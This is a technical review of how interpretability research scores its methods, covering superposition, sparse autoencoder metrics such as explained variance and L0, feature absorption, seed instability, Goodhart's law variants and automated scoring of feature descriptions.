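# Proxy Metrics as Success Criteria for Open Problems in Interpretability

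## What interpretability research tries to learn and how it is scored

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. This research is needed because developers write a training procedure that adjusts a network's parameters until the network performs well, but nobody designs the mechanisms that result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

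That definition is demanding, and researchers can't directly measure whether it has been met. They therefore use proxy metrics, which are numbers they can measure instead. A method that raises the number usually counts as progress, but someone still has to check separately whether anyone understands the network better.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In some kinds of layer, each entry is called a neuron, and the model would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one concept. Some neurons in image classifiers do respond to curves and little else, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several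 unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the picture that most later work has adopted. The model represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. If a text is in French and mentions a dog, the activations are roughly the "French" direction times the strength of the French feature, plus the "dog" direction times the strength of the dog feature. In symbols, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where h is the list of activations, each f is the strength of a feature and each w is its direction.

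A neural network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so storing more than n features means using directions that are not all at right angles. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this interference is rare when the features themselves are rarely present. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a very small network to store five features in two dimensions and read them back through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners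 of a pentagon. Superposition works much better in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

If it does carry over, it explains why nobody has a list of a language model's true features, since examining neurons one by one would not produce one. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures, such as cat-plus-car. "Any property a human can understand" excludes properties that a protein-folding model may have learned but chemists have not yet discovered. They preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The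 assumption that a feature is a single direction is also in doubt, because some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

Whether a feature counts as present in a network also depends partly on which kinds of decoder are allowed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and practice, gives an example with two sparse features stored in one dimension. As the features get rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. Every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained.

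Researchers have ground truth, meaning a known correct answer, only when they build it in, as with synthetic data made from features they chose or small networks whose weights they set by hand. Models trained on board games partly qualify, because the rules determine at least some of what the model ought to represent. For an ordinary language model, researchers have to estimate the features and then judge the estimates indirectly.

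### The usual tools and their scores

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to try to produce the missing list automatically. An SAE is a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the model being studied. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of values, called latents, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Each latent has an associated direction, and the second layer adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active latents, and SAEs are usually scored on the same two properties, by reporting explained variance at a given L0. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature of the model, but the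 training objective does not measure whether they do.

To train a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and collects inputs with and without it, such as true and false statements. She then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the model's activations. The score is the probe's accuracy on inputs it has not seen. A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that because probes detect correlation, they can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output, and recommend treating a probe's success as a hypothesis about what the model uses, to be confirmed by other experiments.

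A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe performs the computation behind one behaviour, such as completing "the capital of France is". To test this, they ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing each component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, such as a prompt about Italy. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains. Researchers often also measure whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts and whether it omits parts that matter.

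### How lists of open problems state success

The review by Sharkey and colleagues describes what 29 researchers from AI companies, non-profit groups and universities would like to be able to do, but quantifies very little of it.

One open problem is decomposition, which means breaking a network into parts to study separately. The stated aim is to carve the network "at its joints", so that the parts explain how it generalises to new inputs. In practice, researchers have pursued this through sparsity, on the theory that a description with fewer active pieces is easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues list that theory as a problem, under the heading "Sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability". They mention description length as a possible replacement but allow that perhaps "no proxy metric is sufficient".

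Circuit discovery has an established score, faithfulness, and one problem is that "circuit faithfulness is low". They argue that a higher score would not fully solve the problem, because a circuit can match the model well on average over a set of prompts but badly on a particular prompt. They also complain that researchers have picked tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes the work look more tractable than it is.

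The most ambitious goal concerns prediction. Sharkey and colleagues would like interpretability to support the claim that "there exists no mechanisms that would cause the model to deliberately behave undesirably". This claim covers situations that nobody has tried, so a score computed on a finite set of prompts can make it more plausible but cannot establish it.

They write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace", and that an explanation of a component should be tested by asking, "Does the hypothesis make good predictions about the neural network's behavior?" An explanation might predict when a component will be active or what ablating it will do. It might account for a strange failure, let a researcher build a handmade replacement for part of the network, or agree with ground truth in a toy network. It might also help with a practical task. They set the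 highest bar for this last test, where the method should compete with the best alternatives on tasks that its inventors did not pick to make it look good.

They think benchmarks should ideally compare explanations with known answers. Researchers can get such answers by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, so that the program is the right explanation, or by imposing a chosen causal structure on a network during training. They also want the field to study a few shared models intensively, as geneticists have done with the fruit fly, but they reasonably worry that methods tuned on small, clean models may fail on the large ones that matter for safety.

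Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty questions from the 2022 toy-model paper and the parts of the 2025 review that bear on superposition. They count two as answered positively, six as having negative findings, three as needing reformulation, and the remaining 39 as partly answered or open. The two positive answers show that one toy model has an exact mathematical solution and that SAEs can be trained on very large language models. Neither establishes that the latents are the model's features. The three questions needing reformulation are in some ways more informative, because Shi and colleagues argue that nobody could evaluate an answer to them without a more explicit target.

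### Goodhart's law

People who distrust proxy metrics usually cite Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart's own wording, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was narrower. He wrote that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, *regressional*, affects every inexact metric. Suppose the metric M equals the goal G plus some random error. Selecting cases with a high M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a method that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above the mean on the goal. Choosing the higher score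 is still right, but the expected improvement is smaller than the difference in scores.

In an *extremal* failure, the metric and the goal are correlated over the range that people have observed, but selection pushes into a range where they are not. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an anemometer that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of reasoning agents, adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

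*Causal* failures occur when someone intervenes to change the metric rather than using it to select among options. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks can raise them without improving the students' learning. *Adversarial* failures require a second party with its own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, colonial administrators in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it.

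The effect of heavily optimising a metric depends on the metric's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal determines which form applies. Optimisation can be counter-productive when very large gaps are not too rare.

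*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about an earlier version of the scheme, objects to the grouping because the regressional kind does not feel like anything the original law was about, and any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. A more serious problem for interpretability is that some of its metrics may never have been related to their goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition does not cover this case, because it describes a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing an existing relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

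### Four ways a score can fail

It helps to sort the failures by what a researcher would observe.

*Noise* is the case where differences in the score are no larger than its own random variation. Suppose a hundred SAE variants are equally good, and each new random seed shifts the evaluation result by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The highest-scoring variant will then score about 0.025 above its true value on average, or about 0.032 with a thousand variants. Its lead is due to chance, even if the score measures exactly the right thing.

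*Invalidity* means that a score does not rise with the thing it is meant to measure, even before anyone optimises it. Shi and colleagues give an example from a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games. One score measured how well the latents could reconstruct the position on the board. It reached 0.52 even at an early layer where probes found little information about the board. Nearly all of this came from pieces that had not yet moved, whose squares are easy to guess. When the starting squares were masked, the score fell to 0.01.

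*Over-optimisation* occurs when a score tracks the goal at first but stops tracking it as people push the score higher. They often do this by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping the changes that raise the score. Sharkey and colleagues describe the limit of making an SAE's dictionary ever larger and sparser to reduce its errors, where the dictionary has one latent for every data point. Reconstruction is then excellent and only one latent is active at a time, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data.

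*Gaming* means raising the score in a way that the author of the problem would reject. Suppose the task is to lower an SAE's reconstruction error, and somebody adds a connection that copies the activations straight to the output, bypassing the latents. The error drops to zero. This is gaming because the connection is concealed, or at least isn't what the author wanted. Researchers also add a very similar term, the error node, but they do so openly to track what an SAE misses, and they don't count that part as explained.

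Noisy, invalid, over-optimised and gamed scores need different remedies. Running more seeds reduces noise but doesn't fix an invalid score, which needs to be replaced. An over-optimised score may still be reliable at moderate values, so researchers can stop optimising earlier or check the results against a second measure. Preventing gaming requires tighter rules and someone to read the submitted work.

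The four also differ in what they are evidence for. A score that never tracked understanding is not evidence of what optimisation pressure does to good scores, so counting it as another confirmation of Goodhart's law would be a mistake. Showing over-optimisation takes at least two observations, one where the score and the goal rose together and a later one where they diverged. A single disappointing result at a high score is consistent with both over-optimisation and a score that never tracked understanding.

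It is unclear whether sparsity fails as a proxy because it is over-optimised or because it was a poor proxy from the start. An SAE may have a latent for words beginning with "e" that doesn't activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant latent covers that word and one active latent is sparser than two. Researchers call this absorption. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a sign that sparsity breaks down as a proxy "with sufficient optimization pressure", which would make it over-optimisation. Shi and colleagues report that a sparsity penalty produces absorption even with only two orthogonal features, one a special case of the other, and no superposition. That looks more like a score that was always better for the wrong dictionary. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether sparser dictionaries were ever more interpretable, and over what range.

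## Reconstruction error and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Whether sparsity was ever a good proxy for interpretability depends on what SAE training rewards. An SAE reads the activations h at one point in a model and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of latents, σ is a function, such as a ReLU, that leaves most of them at zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. In the original design, training adjusts both layers to minimise

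loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, and the number λ sets how much that sum counts. What researchers actually want is a low L0. But a count of active latents jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the sum of the values stands in for it.

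### How reconstruction at a fixed L0 became the yardstick

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − average h‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than the average scores 0.

Another score, loss recovered, measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's ability to predict the next token. Researchers replace h with ĥ inside the model and compare the resulting next-token loss, H_SAE, with the model's ordinary loss, H_model, and with H_zero, its loss with the activations set to zero. The score is (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_model − H_zero). If the loss is 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 95%.

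An SAE can usually reconstruct better by activating more latents, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed. Several newer designs control L0 directly. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest across a batch, so k is the average number per input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench* that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction guided most such design changes. Papers proposing a design typically used that trade-off as their main evidence, while their results on interpretability were often inconclusive. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off as "necessary but not sufficient".

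### Feature absorption

A small example shows why it isn't sufficient. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, whose directions a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. B never occurs without A. The activations are a on the 20% of inputs where A occurs alone, a + b on the 5% where both occur, and zero on the rest.

An SAE with the true dictionary {a, b} reconstructs these inputs perfectly. It uses one latent on 20% of inputs and two on 5%, so its L0 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. Replacing b with (a + b)/√2 lets the second latent reconstruct a + b by itself, so the SAE never needs more than one latent per input. L0 falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and reconstruction is still perfect.

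The SAE's simple encoder can implement this second dictionary. If the first latent has encoder direction a − b and the second has √2 b, the input a produces the values 1 and 0, and the input a + b produces 0 and √2. The penalty used in training also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.27. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the second has a lower loss at every λ above zero. Yet its first latent, which looks like a detector for A, does not activate on one in five occurrences of A.

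Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE on data much like this. The data had four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE's latent for the common feature did not activate on inputs containing the rarer one, and the direction of the rarer feature's latent became a mix of the two features.

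They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. Spelling suits this test because the right answer is always clear. They trained a probe for each initial letter and found the SAE latent closest to each probe. In one SAE, latent 6510 appears to detect words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false activations and misses, is 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

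Latent 1085 points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating it had no significant effect. This shows that the SAE did contain the S information, in a latent that a researcher would have labelled "short".

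"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the main latent activates weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature.

These experiments help to settle whether sparsity is an invalid score or an over-optimised one. For a pair of features like A and B, it is invalid, because the wrong dictionary scores better at any penalty strength and there is no moderate range in which sparsity helps. For the SAE as a whole, the evidence looks more like over-optimisation, because lower L0 went with better letter detectors only down to a point. The latents of the densest SAEs activated on many words with the wrong first letter, and the latents of the sparsest missed many words with the right one. F1 was highest in between,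 at an L0 of around 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 off these curves, because the letters differ a good deal from one another.

### Matryoshka SAEs

If absorption comes from the loss, changing the loss should reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several nested SAEs at once. The smallest must reconstruct the activations using only the first few latents, each larger one adds more latents to those, and the largest uses the whole dictionary.

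In the example above, suppose the smallest SAE has only the latent for A. If that latent activates on every occurrence of A, the reconstruction lacks b on 5% of inputs, and the mean squared error is 0.05. If it doesn't activate when B is present, the reconstruction lacks a + b on those inputs, and the error is 0.10. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, which can outweigh the improvement in sparsity. However, training no longer optimizes the early latents' directions for the full dictionary alone.

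In a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, choosing an SAE design by reconstruction would have ruled out the one that did best on most of the other tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, and ranked fifth of the seven designs at L0 below 100. But between L0 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight measures. These included how well a single latent detects a concept, absorption, and several tests of disentanglement (whether changing a few latents alters one concept and leaves others alone). As the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

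Reconstruction was still somewhat useful as a guide. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, and all the others also beat it on absorption and on three tests of disentanglement. The score correctly identified the worst design but misranked the best ones, as we should expect from over-optimisation across a series of designs. However, the Matryoshka advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, it doesn't appear in the test of removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

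### Known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, whereas the comparisons above judge one indirect score by others. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and made each input a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs of four designs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the SAEs' size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

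When all features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance was therefore not a valid measure of how many features a design recovered.

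The distribution of feature frequencies in the test helps explain the low figures. Frequencies ran from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to about 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. Squared error weights a feature by how often and how strongly it occurs, so whether an SAE has found the rarest half barely affects the error. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. This may be acceptable for someone who wants a compact summary of activations, but it is a poor property when looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

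Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a synthetic dataset with correlated and hierarchical features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso introduced in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). They read the result as confirmation, since most designs again combined high explained variance with poor recovery. But at L0 20 the four designs came in the same order on both measures:

| Design | Explained variance | Mean similarity to true features |
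|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

On this dataset, explained variance was misleading as evidence of success, but it ranked the autoencoders fairly well. Matryoshka came last despite its success in SAEBench. One possible reason is that Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings they had used for their own synthetic data.

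Real language models offer no known answer, so for these they asked whether SAEs beat dictionaries that could not have learned much. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and compared each with three handicapped versions. One had a random decoder that training could not change, so its latents' directions were arbitrary. Another had a random, fixed encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at L0 160, the averages over three seeds were:

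| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines "match" trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for detection, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for how well machine-written descriptions predict when a latent is active.

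That wording is too strong, because the 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither version does well on both tests. Across both models and all versions, the trained SAE was significantly better at detection in 21 of 30 comparisons, at editing in 20, and on explained variance in all 30. So reconstruction distinguished trained dictionaries from handicapped ones more reliably than the tests that were supposed to be closer to interpretability.

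The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. A latent can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with the feature at roughly 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the detection score only to 0.637. This result is better evidence than the 0.8 version for their main point that a good score doesn't show that an SAE found the model's features. They say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not passing judgment on SAEs themselves.

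In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) randomised the model instead of the SAE. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on two image models' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They also trained SAEs on a copy of one of the models, BiomedParse, with random weights. Depending on the settings, the SAEs explained 59 to 92% of the variance in the random model's representations, which overlaps with the 89 to 94% for the trained BiomedParse. But classifiers that used the random model's SAE latents to identify anatomy scored only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The trained models' original representations scored about 0.91, and the best SAEs kept more than 90% of that accuracy.

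Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is an insufficient proxy for usefulness. This is a milder kind of invalidity than the one in the synthetic test, because an SAE that accurately reconstructs a meaningless representation has still done what it was trained to do. The mistake is to treat its accuracy as a sign of meaning. Their comparison supports using a random model as a control. It also shows that the reconstruction score can mislead when comparing two trained models, since the SAEs on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, reconstructed worse than those on BiomedParse but supported slightly better classification.

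### Better encoders can fit noise

The usual encoder computes all the latents in a single step. Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, picks them one at a time. It finds the direction that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used this method to build a new kind of SAE. This more careful search should reconstruct better with the same number of latents, which would count as progress on the usual metric.

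Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on synthetic data, matching pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting superposition noise, the interference between overlapping features, and did not learn the true features. The encoder uses the residual from each step to choose the next feature, which gives it more chances to fit this noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that more expressive encoders can easily overfit.

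This case is best described as over-optimisation. Across the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on the same dataset, explained variance and recovery rose together, but they stopped doing so when a stronger method improved reconstruction further. It isn't gaming, because nobody set out to cheat. Choosing the encoder to raise the score while knowing about this effect would be closer to gaming.

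### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If the loss picked out a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

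Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared proportion was 30%. The unshared latents were often interpretable, so poor quality doesn't explain their absence from other runs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of features.

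Explained variance does not determine the dictionary, even though the score has little noise. It was very repeatable in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, changing by about 0.001 between seeds. Its failure to determine the dictionary makes it invalid for finding the one true list of features, but not for finding a workable description.

Some of the pattern also suggests over-optimisation. Agreement between seeds was higher for the older ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and it fell as dictionaries grew. Switching to TopK and enlarging the dictionary both tend to improve reconstruction. But longer training improved agreement, so lowering the loss doesn't always make dictionaries less reproducible. Matryoshka training may not help, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested structure does not guarantee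 that the same useful features recur across runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with half as many latents as the Pythia SAEs, and estimated how often each latent would reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

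To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues removed each kind from the reconstruction separately, taking out four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both explained variance and the model's predictions. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. They also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each run divided that region differently. On this account, SAE training reliably finds the region, but the directions it learns within it are arbitrary.

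To make SAEs more reproducible, they also pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new SAE, which they then trained briefly. The resulting SAE was more reproducible and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It also remained competitive on the SAEBench measures.

The defence works best for common features. A rarely active latent contributes little to explained variance whether it is real or spurious, so a small contribution doesn't show that the latent is unimportant. Gerasimov and colleagues themselves found that further training moved some latents back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

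### Changing what the squared error counts

Another repair changes which errors matter most but keeps the architecture the same. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied SAEs near a model's last linear layer, which turns activations into a score for each possible output. Suppose that layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. For an SAE trained on the output scores, an error in the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second, so training does almost nothing to reduce errors in the second. Xiao and Wilson undid the multiplication before training, which changed how the errors were weighted without changing the information the SAE received.

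In a synthetic test with features created before the scaling, training the SAE on unscaled rather than scaled data raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When the features were created after the scaling, the SAE trained on scaled data did better, reaching 0.836 compared with 0.482 for the one trained on unscaled data. The score was valid when the coordinates matched those in which the features were sparse and much less valid when they didn't, even though the information was identical.

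Xiao and Wilson tried 18 settings across three language models. SAEs trained without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18, and SAEs trained on the output scores reconstructed those scores better in 17. Each kind of SAE almost always did better on the error it was trained to reduce. Researchers can't use reconstruction error to choose between the two because nobody knows in which coordinates a real model's features are sparse.

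## Scores for machine-written explanations of features

The autointerp score is a more direct attempt to measure interpretability than explained variance or L0. It measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a short description of it. Other language models write the descriptions because a large SAE has too many latents for people to describe.

### From activating texts to a score

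Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used version of the procedure and released it as a software library called Delphi. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it for a short description. They then gave the description and new excerpts to a scorer, also a language model, which had to predict which excerpts activated the latent.

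In an earlier method, simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less and require only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and picks those that fit the description. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. If the description is "positions in American football", a mark on "tight end" is right and a mark on "about" is wrong.

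Each description was tested on 100 excerpts that activated the latent, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 that didn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. Descriptions of individual neurons scored much lower than descriptions of SAE latents.

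The scores also agreed fairly well with human judgement. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This is good evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary. However, a description can fit every excerpt that activates a latent and also fit many that don't activate it.

### Why a description that is too broad can score well

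Suppose a latent is active only on texts about chess openings, and its description is "texts about chess". Of a million excerpts, 1,000 are about chess, and 100 of those activate the latent. Someone who used the description to find excerpts that activate the latent would be wrong about 900 of the 1,000 they picked.

The detection test would rarely reveal this. All 100 activating excerpts are about chess, so the scorer labels them correctly. The other 100 come at random from the 999,900 excerpts that don't activate the latent, of which only 900 are about chess. On average, the test includes 0.09 of these chess excerpts, so the description gets a perfect score about nine times in ten. A description that is too narrow scores much lower. If "the Sicilian Defence" covers 30 of the 100 activating excerpts, it scores (30 + 100) / 200, or 65%.

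Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random excerpts rarely come close to what activates them. They also give a real example, a latent described as responding to web addresses that contain query parameters. That description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer mostly had to tell links from other text, but only 0.19 on simulation, where it had to work out which part of the link mattered.

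Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the negative examples are excerpts that activate similar latents. Random negatives are still used, though. For instance, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) scored descriptions on 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per latent.

### Feature sensitivity

In the chess example, the problem may be the latent rather than the description. The model could have a general chess feature that the latent captures only when the text is about openings, much as the "starts with S" latent missed "short". Autointerp can't easily detect this, because its positive examples are all texts that activated the latent. Texts that should have activated it but didn't can appear only among the random negatives, where they are rare.

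Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of those texts that activated it. A low sensitivity can't be due to a bad description, because none was used. Omitting descriptions also seems to have produced better test texts, because in early trials adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent.

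They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity and autointerp scores correlated at only 0.24. Of 1,347 latents with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So about 6% of the latents that looked most interpretable were unreliable detectors. That share is small, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a particular latent to monitor, say, harmful requests.

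GPT-4.1-mini may have misunderstood the original excerpts. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents with real activating excerpts and unrelated texts, and asked people to compare each with examples for the latent. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real excerpts indistinguishable from the examples, so most of the failures were due to the latents rather than to GPT-4.1-mini.

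Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs they tried. Autointerp scores tend to rise with width. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to 131,000 raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. Someone who widened an SAE to improve its autointerp score could therefore make its latents less reliable. The size of the problem is uncertain because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. In the million-latent SAE, this removed 79% of the latents.

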